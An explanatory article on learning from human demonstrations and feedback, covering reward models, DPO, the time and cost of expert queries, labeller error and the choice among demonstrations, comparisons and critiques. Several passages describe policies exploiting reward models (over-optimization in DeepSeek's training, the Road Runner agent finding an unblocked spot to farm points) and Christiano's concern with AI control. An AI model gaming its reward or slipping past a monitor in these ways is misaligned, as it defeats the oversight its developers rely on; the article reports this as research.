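# Learning from human demonstrations and feedback with limited expert time

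## How machines learn from people, and why expert time is scarce

Learning from human demonstrations and feedback is a branch of machine learning in which a person, rather than a hand-written formula, supplies the goal. The person may do the task while a computer records it, step in when a machine goes wrong, or say which of two attempts is better. Engineers use these methods when they cannot write down what counts as success. For example, nobody has a satisfactory formula for a neatly folded shirt or sound medical advice, though a competent person can recognise both. The drawback is that the person has far less time available than the computer.

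The expert is the person whose demonstrations or judgments the system learns from, such as a physician or a trained contractor. A query is a single request to the expert. The policy is the rule the system uses to pick its actions, and it is usually a neural network.

### A robot that folds shorts

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm to fold a pair of shorts in three folds. They started with 138 demonstrations, which are recordings of the task that pair camera images with the arm's movements. They used behaviour cloning, which trains a neural network, called a policy, to take the images from one moment and output the movement that followed in the recording. The cloned policy succeeded in two of 20 trials. The demonstrations varied in quality, and behaviour cloning copies clumsy folds along with neat ones.

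Cloning can also fail when a small slip leaves the cloth in a shape that no recording contains, because the policy then has nothing to copy. Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026), in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, traced most failures of their cloth-folding robots to such unfamiliar states. One remedy is to collect corrections. For *ClothDojo* (2026), a garment-folding system trained in simulation, the developers let the policy run 800 times per task. A person then picked out runs in which the robot repeated itself or made the cloth worse, rewound the simulation to a chosen moment and took over from there.

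A comparison requires less of the expert, who only has to choose the better of two attempts. In the shorts experiment, people watched 239 pairs of videos and judged each pair on criteria such as wrinkles, alignment and speed. The policy trained on these judgments succeeded in 55% of trials, while the policy trained on a single overall verdict per pair succeeded in 25%, the same rate as cloning that also used the robot's own successful attempts. The detail in the judgments therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice alone, although 20 trials per method give only rough percentages.

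Human judgments can be useful even when demonstrations are available. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) assumes that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it, and that people could therefore train systems to do things they cannot do themselves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) adds that systems trained on demonstrations struggle to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

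### From choices to a score

A comparison covers only the two attempts in it. To extend it to others, researchers train a reward model, a network that takes in an attempt and returns a number, the reward, meant to rise with the expert's opinion of it. The expert never supplies that number. The link between the hidden rewards and the visible choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

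P(expert prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two attempts. Suppose the reward model gives a neat fold 2 and a crumpled one 1. The difference is 1, so under the formula the chance that the expert prefers the neat fold is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal rewards give 50%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts each player's chance of winning.

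Training uses the formula to find rewards that fit the recorded choices. For each choice, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the expert prefers the neat fold and 1.31 if the expert prefers the crumpled one. The computer adjusts the network to make the total penalty over all comparisons as small as it can. People also make mistakes, even on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that an answer was random. This assumption lowers the predicted probability for the neat fold from 73% to 71% and keeps any prediction from rising above 95%.

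Once the reward model fits the choices, it can score the policy's attempts in the expert's place, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a penalty that developers of language models commonly add for drifting too far from a reference policy, typically the one trained on demonstrations. Without the penalty, the policy may find outputs that the reward model scores highly but people do not like.

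*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, known as DPO, that trains a language model on comparisons with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It starts from a mathematical fact about the penalised problem. The best policy takes the reference policy's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Solving that relation for the reward gives

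r(answer) = β × log(policy's probability / reference policy's probability) + a constant

where β sets the strength of the penalty and the constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, so the constant drops out, and the policy's own probabilities can stand in for the rewards. Take β = 1 and a policy that has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another. The implied difference in reward is log 4, about 1.39, and the implied chance that the expert prefers the first answer is 80%. Training adjusts the policy until such predictions fit the expert's choices. Moletta and colleagues applied DPO and several relatives of it to folding robots. DPO is simpler to run, but for someone short of expert hours it is not automatically the better choice: Liu and colleagues note that an explicit reward model can have the advantage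 when data are scarce.

### Why nobody can score everything

Reinforcement learning requires a great many attempts, each with a score. If a robot practises for 1,000 hours, a person watching at normal speed would need 25 forty-hour weeks to see all of it once. Christiano and colleagues called direct human scoring "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and they trained their own systems with feedback on less than 1% of the systems' interactions.

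Language models practise on an even larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a training run of 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers. At one minute per answer, a person would need about 89,000 hours to grade them, or 44 years of full-time work. DeepSeek needed no human graders for that run because the tasks were in mathematics, programming and logic, where a program can check the result. No such check exists for folded shorts or medical advice. For general requests, DeepSeek used reward models, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of a later training stage, because it found that more steps led the policy to exploit them. This is over-optimization, which means training so hard against a reward model that its score rises while true quality falls. A reward model can apply an expert's judgments to far more answers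 than the expert could grade, but it becomes less reliable as the policy moves into behaviour that no expert has judged, and someone then has to judge the new behaviour.

### Queries, information and time

A project's query budget is the number of queries, or of expert hours, it can use. The simplest approach is random selection, which picks the pairs for comparison by chance. In active learning, the learner chooses the pairs, usually based on the answers so far. This can help because some answers carry more information than others. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the reward model already gives one fold a 95% chance of winning, the answer can carry at most 0.29 bits; at 73% it can carry up to 0.84. These are upper limits because part of the uncertainty may come from the expert's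 own inconsistency, which more questions won't remove. In some of the 2017 experiments, however, active learning did worse than random selection.

Claims about savings often fail to distinguish between the number of queries, the information in the answers and the time the expert spends. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports all three for one task, sorting words into positive and negative. The researchers measured answering times with people recruited online, but used simulated labellers, programs that answer in place of a person, for the learning runs. The last column below multiplies the paper's seconds per answer by its number of queries.

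| Query | Most information per answer | Time per answer | Queries to reach 75% accuracy | Total answering time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 bit | 4.4 s | 1,310 | 95 min |
| Pick the most positive (or most negative) of four words and label it | 3 bits | 6.5 s | 468 | 51 min |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 6.9 bits | 17.3 s | 191 | 55 min |

Ranking is almost seven times as efficient per query as labelling, and well over twice as efficient as picking one word out of four. But it takes only about 42% less total time than labelling, and about the same total time as picking or slightly more. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore propose choosing queries by the expected bits of information per unit of resource spent, which may be seconds.

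The same kind of query can also take very different amounts of time. Contractors in the 2017 experiments compared two short video clips in three to five seconds, while annotators for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed 419 seconds to compare two long written answers. A thousand comparisons would take a little over an hour at the first pace and about 116 hours at the second, and specialists' hours cost more. Some researchers now account for this difference. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) plots its results against minutes of feedback, since a comparison takes longer than a simple label. Asking several questions per viewing can also save time. In the shorts project and its sister tasks, people who judged several criteria for each pair of videos produced each label about 1.85 times as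 fast.

Counting the minutes people spend teaching a robot doesn't measure how physically demanding the work is. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants who answered comparisons rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, while a separate group who guided the robot by hand rated it at 31.7.

Much of the published evidence does not measure human time. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most robotics research on human preferences uses a programmed reward function instead of people, because people cost too much. A simulated labeller answers instantly and never tires, so researchers who use one can report how many queries they saved but have no human time to measure.

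### Christiano's "Efficient feedback"

Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 paper, had earlier described the problem in *Efficient feedback*, an essay on the website Arbital. He begins with image classification, where people label a set of photographs once and any number of research groups can train classifiers on the same labels. This reuse fails when people judge what a system produces, because the range of possible outputs is huge and each system produces different ones. It also fails when a system acts on its surroundings, since different systems end up in different situations and need different training data.

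His example is a system that answers questions. Developers could collect questions with human-written answers and reuse them indefinitely, but training on them treats any answer that differs from the human's as worthless. It also pushes the system to answer as a person would, even where it could do better or should admit that it doesn't know something every person knows. And in a long conversation, users will respond to the system's peculiar errors with remarks that the collection doesn't contain. Scoring the system's own answers avoids these problems, but the scores apply only to that system, and developers must gather new ones as its answers change.

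Christiano cared about the expense of human feedback because of AI control, the problem of keeping capable AI systems acting as people intend. He thought more human involvement in training was generally better for control, and several approaches he favoured needed a lot of it. If feedback stays expensive, developers will tend towards methods that involve people less. He also thought the expense was already hindering experiments. In a grant summary published by Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, he expected meaningful human control to become "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI grew more capable.

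One remedy the essay lists is to train an evaluator to predict the expert's ratings and use it to train the main system, with both learning in parallel. This is essentially the reward model that he and his colleagues built in 2017. He saw an advantage in comparisons here, because "which is better?" remains a usable question as the system improves, whereas absolute scores need constant adjustment. The other remedies are active learning and semi-supervised learning, which combines a little expert feedback with the plentiful data that no expert has judged.

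A companion essay on Arbital shows how little of the scoring people might need to do. The system receives an automatic reward R on every trial. On a random fraction ε of trials, the expert also provides the true score A, and the system adds a correction of (A − R)/ε to the reward. Suppose a camera check gives a fold 0.6, the expert would give it 0.8, and the expert sees one trial in a hundred. The correction is then 0.2/0.01 = 20, which averages out to 0.2 per trial. This brings the average reward to 0.8, the same as the expert's score. However, such large, rare corrections make learning erratic, and they grow as R becomes less accurate. Christiano proposes replacing R with a trained prediction of A, so that little is left to correct.

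He conceded that it was "certainly not obvious" that this could work as well as he hoped. He also thought the system would still need the expert, and that how often it must consult a person at minimum depends less on how much it has to learn than on the need to guard against adversarial errors.

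## What each question costs the expert in time, effort and mistakes

Research papers usually report how many queries they used, but a specialist's contract runs in hours. Four numbers convert one into the other:

hours = queries × time per answer × people per query + training time

The time per answer includes reading or watching as well as deciding. If three people each judge 1,000 comparisons at two minutes apiece, judging takes 100 hours, and an hour's training for each person brings the total to 103. The labour cost is the total hours multiplied by the hourly rate.

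A query often takes more than one person's time, because a second person checks the first one's work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on people who train AI, describes a project at Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for this work. Several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. Each task took them hours, and then other workers reviewed the result. The project stopped two days after one writer joined, so any time that writer had spent learning the job led to only two days of work.

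### The 2017 experiments

Estimates of expert time usually start with the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, because their contractors spent little time and the paper reports how much. The contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task and then watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. They could choose a clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell". The reward model learned from ties, but the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers, so the time spent on those did not help train it.

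For eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, the researchers put 700 queries to people. Answering 700 queries takes 35 to 58 minutes at the contractors' pace of three to five seconds each. Policies trained on these answers, without access to the tasks' true reward, came close to the performance of policies trained on that reward. Seven Atari games needed 5,500 human queries each. The policies learned a good deal on most of the games and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some, but the policy trained by people on Qbert never got past the first level. The paper suggests that short clips of that game may confuse viewers.

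The contractors also played each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. Answering 5,500 queries takes roughly five hours, so this practice adds little if one person does all the work. If ten people shared the work, their practice would add 50 minutes in total, or about a sixth of the answering time.

Reinforcement learning could already master those games from their scores, so the more interesting demonstrations were behaviours that had no score. The researchers taught the hopping robot to do backflips with 900 queries in under an hour, or less than four seconds per answer. They taught a two-legged robot to run on one leg with 800 queries, also in under an hour, and a simulated driver to stay level with other cars with about 1,300 queries. The researchers gave this feedback themselves. They knew exactly what they wanted and needed no training, so a project that hires outsiders will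 probably need more time.

The researchers repeated the experiments, replacing the human labellers with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. On most Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the same number from the program or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer labels from the program. The researchers suggest that the gap may be due to human mistakes, disagreements between contractors, or people labelling in bursts, so that many labels covered the same stretch of the policy's learning.

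In two cases people did better than the program. They had been instructed to prefer a four-legged robot that was standing upright, and in the driving game they tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. Both preferences helped the policy learn. Each human result comes from a single run, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but anyone planning a project from simulated results should allow for up to twice as many queries.

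**Clip length.** Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Past a certain length, the time they needed grew roughly in proportion to the clip, so the researchers looked for the shortest clips in that range. On the robotics tasks, matching the results from clips with single frames would have taken significantly more comparisons. Whole attempts take more time per comparison. Earlier work had asked people to compare complete attempts, and the 2017 project collected about 100 times as many comparisons with less than ten times the human time.

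**Random and early-only queries.** To choose its questions, the system trained three reward models on different samples of the answers. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and sent people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In tests with simulated labels, this method did worse than random selection on some tasks. The researchers called it a crude approximation.

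Asking all the questions at the start of training also worked badly. In Pong, a table-tennis game, one policy trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model was trained only on an untrained policy's play, so it captured only part of what mattered in the game.

This last result affects when the expert must be available more than how many hours they work. An Atari run took about a day, and the questions had to be spread across it, with more of them early on. The contractors signed up for time slots and were told that the server would sometimes run out of clips, and to wait a minute and reload when it did. The formula leaves out this waiting and the disruption to someone who has other work.

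**Comparisons against scores.** In another test, the simulated labeller gave each clip its exact total reward instead of a preference. Learning from comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better. The researchers also found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

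In the paper, about 5,000 labels took five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computer for one day's training cost about $25. Because labour already cost little more than computing, the researchers concluded that reducing the number of questions would soon stop being worthwhile. That conclusion was reasonable for people judging two-second clips at minimum wage, but it may not hold for experts, whose time is more expensive.

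### The same sum for a specialist

Suppose instead that each comparison takes ten minutes because the expert, who charges $400 an hour, has to read two long legal memos. The table shows the formula's results with one person per query and no training time.

| Project | Queries | Time per answer | Total time | Hourly rate | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot, 2017 | 700 | 3–5 s | 35–58 min | $7.25 | $4–7 |
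| Atari game, 2017 | 5,500 | 3–5 s | 4.6–7.6 h | $7.25 | $33–55 |
| Legal memos | 700 | 10 min | 117 h | $400 | $46,700 |
| Legal memos | 5,500 | 10 min | 917 h | $400 | $366,700 |

Halving the number of queries would have saved the 2017 researchers two to four dollars per robot. It would save the legal project more than $23,000 and 58 hours of a lawyer's time, so even a lot of computing to choose better questions would be cheap by comparison. The published figure of 700 queries comes from a simulated labeller. If people are only half as useful, the bill for the memos would rise to about $93,000.

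The $400 is at the high end of advertised rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, found recruiters offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to condensed-matter physicists and up to $120 to software engineers. Typical offers are much lower. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists the median advertised rate on each platform that recruits for this work. On 4 December 2026, those medians ran from $20 to $141 an hour for law, from $37 to $180 for medicine and nursing, and from $30 to $110 for software. They vary partly because platforms hire in different countries. Across all fields, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gave a median of $50 an hour, from 3,262 advertised rates.

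Figures for actual earnings are scarcer. Staton reported in a *Financial Times* profile that Mercor paid its experts an average of $95 an hour, with some radiologists earning up to $375. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* gives a later, second-hand figure of $110 for Mercor's average in October 2026. At that rate, the 700 legal comparisons would cost about $12,800, a little over a quarter of the price at $400. These figures exclude any fee a platform charges the AI developer on top of the expert's pay.

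An hourly rate is also a poor guide to how many hours anyone gets. Staton's profile reports that Mercor pays about $2 million a day to some 30,000 people. At $95 an hour, that is an average of about 42 minutes per person per day. EconoTimes warns that listings do not show how consistently contractors find paid work.

Pay for less specialised work can be very low. Ngo (2025), in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, reported that Mercor ended a project paying $21 an hour and offered its contractors another at $16. A researcher writing for the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research institute, found that specialists in rich countries earned A$400 to A$800 an hour, though such tasks were rare. Most of the workers interviewed did general tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects in images, and usually earned A$6 a day or less.

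The expert may also work unpaid hours. *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person account, says its writer spent 20 unpaid hours on tests before getting a contract at $52 an hour. Averaged over those hours and the first 40 paid ones, the rate was about $35 an hour. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on US data workers, lists unpaid training and waiting for work among the workers' complaints. A developer who counts only invoiced hours will therefore underestimate how much human time a method uses.

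### When the expert has to wait for something to judge

The calculations so far covered only queries that were worth asking. But sometimes the expert has to spot a rare event, and spends most of the time watching nothing happen. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) calculated how much of the expert's time this takes.

The researchers wanted a system to learn a video game without ever making a catastrophic move, even early in training. A person watched every frame of the slowed-down game and blocked any such move before it took effect. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over. The scheme prevented every catastrophe in Space Invaders and in Pong, where a catastrophe meant the paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen. In Road Runner, where it meant losing a life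 on the first level, the scheme cut deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

Their estimate of the human time is

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs per observation, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker must see in order to learn, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, N was 120 and ρ was 166. The product is about 16,000 seconds, or a little over four hours.

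The first two numbers are hard to change much, since people cannot react in under about a tenth of a second and the Blocker needs its examples. The third can vary enormously. An untrained system tries to enter the forbidden zone very often, which is why ρ was only 166. After about 200,000 frames the system had learned to stay away, and catastrophic attempts fell to roughly one in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with a system that already avoided the zone this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of uninterrupted watching. That is about 2,700 hours, or 67 forty-hour weeks, to teach one very simple rule, and at $400 an hour it would cost over a million dollars. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms, they estimated at least a year.

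A better system can make the expert's job longer, because its mistakes are rarer and take more time to find. Suppose a physician needs to find 120 examples of dangerous drug advice, and a chatbot gives such advice in one conversation out of 1,000. At a minute per conversation, the search takes 2,000 hours. If a filter passes on only suspicious conversations, and one in 20 of those is dangerous, the search takes 40 hours. But the physician will never see the kinds of dangerous advice that the filter fails to recognise.

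Saunders and colleagues saw the same difficulty with their own proposals. One was to let the person take a break whenever the system was far from danger, but the rule for calling the person back would have to catch every new kind of catastrophe, which is nearly as hard as the original problem. Another was to train on a system that seeks out catastrophes, which lowers ρ directly but is only acceptable where the catastrophes are harmless or the person can reliably block them. However, the Pong Blocker also worked on other systems, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, so the person did not have to repeat the four hours for each new system.

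### Effort

Two queries that take equally long can differ greatly in how tiring they are. The usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. After a task, people rate it from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how badly they think they did. Many researchers just average the six ratings. In the original version, people also compare all 15 pairs of scales and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they pick a scale becomes its weight in the average.

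The weights can change the score. For example, someone who has spent an afternoon comparing legal memos might rate mental demand at 70, effort at 60, time pressure at 50, frustration at 40, poor performance at 30 and physical demand at 5. The plain average is 42.5. If the person picks mental demand five times, effort four, time pressure three, poor performance twice, frustration once and physical demand never, the weighted score is 56.

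An average can also hide an important difference on a single scale. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, hand-guiding a robot and answering comparisons were about 28 points apart on physical demand, but a gap of that size changes the unweighted average of six scales by less than five points. The separate scales are more useful for judging whether a method is bearable for a full working day.

NASA-TLX scores do not convert into hours or dollars, so they can't go into the cost formula, but they help in choosing between methods that take about the same time. The scores also depend on when researchers collect them. A rating given at the end of a ten-minute experiment describes only those ten minutes, but the memo project needs someone to keep going for three working weeks.

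### Mistakes, and how many more answers they require

Experts also get some answers wrong, and each wrong answer has to be outweighed by correct ones. If the mistakes are random, information theory gives a rough idea of the price. If a share e of the answers is wrong, an answer that could have carried one bit carries only

1 + e × log₂(e) + (1 − e) × log₂(1 − e) bits

Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which would imply that 5% of answers are wrong, since half of the random ones are right by chance. The table shows how different error rates would affect a project that needs 700 perfect answers at ten minutes each.

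| Wrong answers | Bits per answer | Answers needed | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 700 | 117 h |
| 5% | 0.71 | 980 | 163 h |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1,320 | 220 h |
| 20% | 0.28 | 2,520 | 420 h |

By this measure, a labeller who is wrong about 11% of the time is half as useful as a perfect one. Such errors may partly explain the weaker robotics results of 2017, although the contractors' uneven pace could have had the same effect.

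A common safeguard against mistakes is to ask three people each question and take the majority answer. If each person is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But this uses three answers to produce one, worth about 0.82 bits, whereas giving each person a different question would yield 1.59 bits in total. New questions are therefore usually a better use of expert time when training a reward model. Repeated questions are more useful for estimating how often people err. If two people are each wrong 10% of the time, they will disagree on 18% of questions, so researchers who observe 18% disagreement can infer the error rate and then calculate how many answers they need.

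Experts don't always agree with themselves either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two collections of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases where one person scored two very similar prompt-response pairs at least 15 points apart. Such cases were routine for the typical rater, not just for a few careless ones. Some of these gaps may reflect real differences between the pairs, but the finding suggests that replacing the worst raters would solve only part of the problem.

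People can disagree without anyone being mistaken. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long. If 60% of lawyers prefer the longer of two memos, the correct prediction is 60%, and more answers will only make that estimate more precise. If the developer wants a single standard, writing it into the instructions is cheaper than paying for more votes.

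Collecting more comparisons also doesn't help when labellers share a bias, because the extra data strengthens that bias in the reward model. The textbook lists biases towards longer answers and towards fluent answers that are wrong. Its suggested remedies include checking facts, using expert labellers and controlling for length during evaluation.

Fatigue could produce either kind of error. A tired expert may guess more often, which means more queries are needed, or may start to favour whichever answer is quicker to read, which more queries will not fix. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that a rater's condition can shift during a session and distort the labels systematically, and that the distortion may persist through the reward model into the policy. This is a hypothesis to test, and firm numbers on how quickly labellers tire are hard to find. The textbook recommends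 calibration tasks and periodic audits to guard against labels that drift over time. In the memo project, repeating 35 of the 700 comparisons at different points in the working day would take just under six hours and cost about $2,300. It would catch a large change in the expert's standards, but probably not a subtle one.

Correcting old labels can be a better use of time than collecting new ones. The first Blocker that Saunders and colleagues built for Road Runner worked until the game-playing system, after 16 million frames, learned that it could die unblocked in the top right corner of the screen and replay part of the first level for extra points. The researchers went back through the 20,000 frames they had labelled, spent 20 minutes fixing mistakes and trained the Blocker again. Deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, for about 7% more human time. Frames on which the Blocker disagreed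 with the human label were good candidates for a mistake, which helped the researchers know where to look.

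## Choosing between demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

An expert with ten minutes could compare two short drafts, mark the mistakes in one, or write part of a better one. The best use of the time depends on how much the system can learn from each task and whether the expert can do it.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where people tend to pick options with a higher reward. A comparison is a choice between two attempts, so it carries at most one bit of information. A demonstration is a choice among everything the expert could have done. On a grid with four possible moves per step, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 eight-step paths, so demonstrating one could carry up to 16 bits. The useful amount is usually much smaller, because many paths are equally good and the expert's choice among them gives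 no information about the reward.

The kind of feedback a person chooses to give can also be informative. In a simulated example, a person could either redirect a robot or switch it off. A learner that took this choice into account ruled out more candidate rewards than one that used only the feedback itself, unless the person chose at random.

| Feedback | What the learner gets | What the expert must do | Main weakness |
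|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | An example of good behaviour | Perform the task well | Covers only the situations the expert entered |
| Comparison | Which of two attempts is better | Watch or read both | Doesn't show how to improve either |
| Rating | Rough quality of one attempt | Keep to a steady scale | Hides differences between attempts with the same score |
| Critique | Which parts of an attempt are good or bad | Mark where the quality changes | A "bad" mark doesn't show what would be right |
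| Correction | A better version of one attempt | Know how to fix it | Covers only behaviour close to that attempt |
| Stop | The point at which behaviour became unacceptable | Watch continuously | Doesn't show what would be right |

Demonstrations are the most demanding, because the expert has to be good at the task. Robot arms with many joints are hard to steer, and even skilled people may not want a machine to copy them. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites research suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. Judging doesn't require the same skill. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), describes a system that learned from people's live approval and disapproval and outperformed its trainers at the task.

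Corrections combine demonstrations and comparisons, since the expert both judges an attempt and improves it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats a correction as a comparison in which the expert prefers the corrected version to the original. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) notes that people often correct a robot by pushing its arm.

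### Critiques

Attempts are hard to compare when each goes wrong in a different place. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, Cui and Niekum (2018) instead show the expert a single attempt. The expert marks the points where the attempt turns from good to bad or back, then labels the stretches in between, and each label applies to every step in its stretch. In tests on simulated grids, an eight-step path needed two marks on average and gave the learner eight labelled steps.

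A "good" label usually gives the learner more information than a "bad" one. If there are four possible moves, "good" identifies a right one, while "bad" leaves three to consider. Cui and Niekum therefore expected critiques to lag behind an existing method that asks the expert to demonstrate the right move in the eight squares where the learner is least certain. After four rounds of questions on the grids, critiques were behind that method but ahead of critiques of randomly chosen paths. After 12 rounds they had nearly caught up, and on the simpler grids they were ahead. They also did better for a given amount of expert effort, because the expert made two or three marks per round instead of demonstrating eight moves.

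This advantage depends on counting a mark and a demonstrated move as equal effort. A program simulated the expert, so nobody measured how long either takes a person. People would have to follow the whole path before marking it, although a single move in an isolated square can also be hard to judge. With long documents, reading takes most of the expert's time. A critique requires reading only one memo, while a comparison requires two, and the critique also shows which paragraphs need work.

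### Demonstrate first, then compare

Demonstrations give a broad but imprecise idea of what the expert wants, and comparisons can settle the details. Bıyık and colleagues combined them in a method called DemPref:

1. Designers choose a few measurable features of the robot's movement, such as its distance from the goal and from an obstacle. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the robot has to learn the weights.
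2. The program starts with many candidate sets of weights and treats them as equally likely.
3. The expert gives one or more demonstrations. For each one, the program multiplies each candidate's probability by exp(β × R), where R is the reward that the candidate assigns to the demonstration. A larger β means more trust in the expert's skill. The program then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.
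4. The program picks two paths to compare. It looks for a pair where it can't predict the answer but the expert should find the choice easy.
5. The program multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that an expert with those weights would have given the answer it received, and rescales again. It returns to step 4 until no question is worth its cost.

For example, suppose one candidate reward function mostly rewards reaching the goal and another mostly rewards avoiding the obstacle. An expert who struggles with the controls stays far from the obstacle. This demonstration has a reward of 1 under the goal candidate and 2 under the obstacle candidate. With β = 1, the obstacle candidate's probability rises from 50% to 73%.

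The robot then offers the expert a direct path and a detour. The direct path scores two points higher than the detour under the goal candidate and two points lower under the obstacle candidate. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore gives an 88% chance that the expert will choose the direct path if the goal candidate is right, and a 12% chance if the obstacle candidate is right. If the expert does choose it, the goal candidate's probability rises from 27% to 73%, so a single clear comparison outweighs the clumsy demonstration.

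A demonstration carries the same information whenever the expert gives it, because the program does not influence its content. But the program chooses the comparisons, and it can choose better ones after a demonstration has ruled out some candidates. Bıyık and colleagues present a proof that, under their model, demonstrating first provides at least as much information as demonstrating last. The reasoning is clearest for a single question and less secure for a series, because the program plans only one question ahead. In simulations with one demonstration and 15 questions, demonstrating first was consistently but only slightly better. The argument does not cover experts who watch what the robot gets wrong and then demonstrate that part of the task.

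Having a demonstration at all made a much bigger difference. With one demonstration, ten comparisons estimated the weights as accurately as 30 comparisons without one in a driving task, 35 in a moon landing and 20 with a simulated robot arm, so the demonstration replaced 10 to 25 comparisons. If each comparison takes five seconds, a demonstration saves time only if it takes less than about one to two minutes, depending on the task. If each comparison takes a minute, the limit is 10 to 25 minutes.

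Further demonstrations helped less reliably. Three worked better than one in the moon landing task, but in the driving task they helped only early on. With the robot arm, where good demonstrations are harder to produce, three were worse than one. Poor demonstrations can lead the program to assign high probability to the wrong weights, and it then needs extra comparisons to correct the error.

The researchers also asked 15 people to train a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person tried two methods: five demonstrations alone, and one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these numbers because they gave similar accuracy with a simulated user. But people thought the robot trained with the combined method did the task significantly better, and they preferred that method for future use. Many struggled with the keyboard controls.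 Some of the robots trained only on demonstrations never reached for the goal, because the program had given too much weight to avoiding the block.

But participants did not rate the combined method as easier. The program took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so answering 15 questions meant more than 11 minutes of waiting. The study shows that combining the methods can produce a better robot, but it does not show that doing so saves time.

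These savings apply to learning the weights of a few features that designers have already chosen. A neural network that works from camera images, as in the shorts-folding project, needs far more of both kinds of feedback.

### Training on more than two kinds

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated tasks, mostly involving robot movement or driving. A program generated all the feedback, which consisted of ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of description. The descriptions scored or compared groups of similar situations and actions instead of particular attempts. They generally worked better than the other kinds, although demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Comparisons, the usual choice, had no general advantage.

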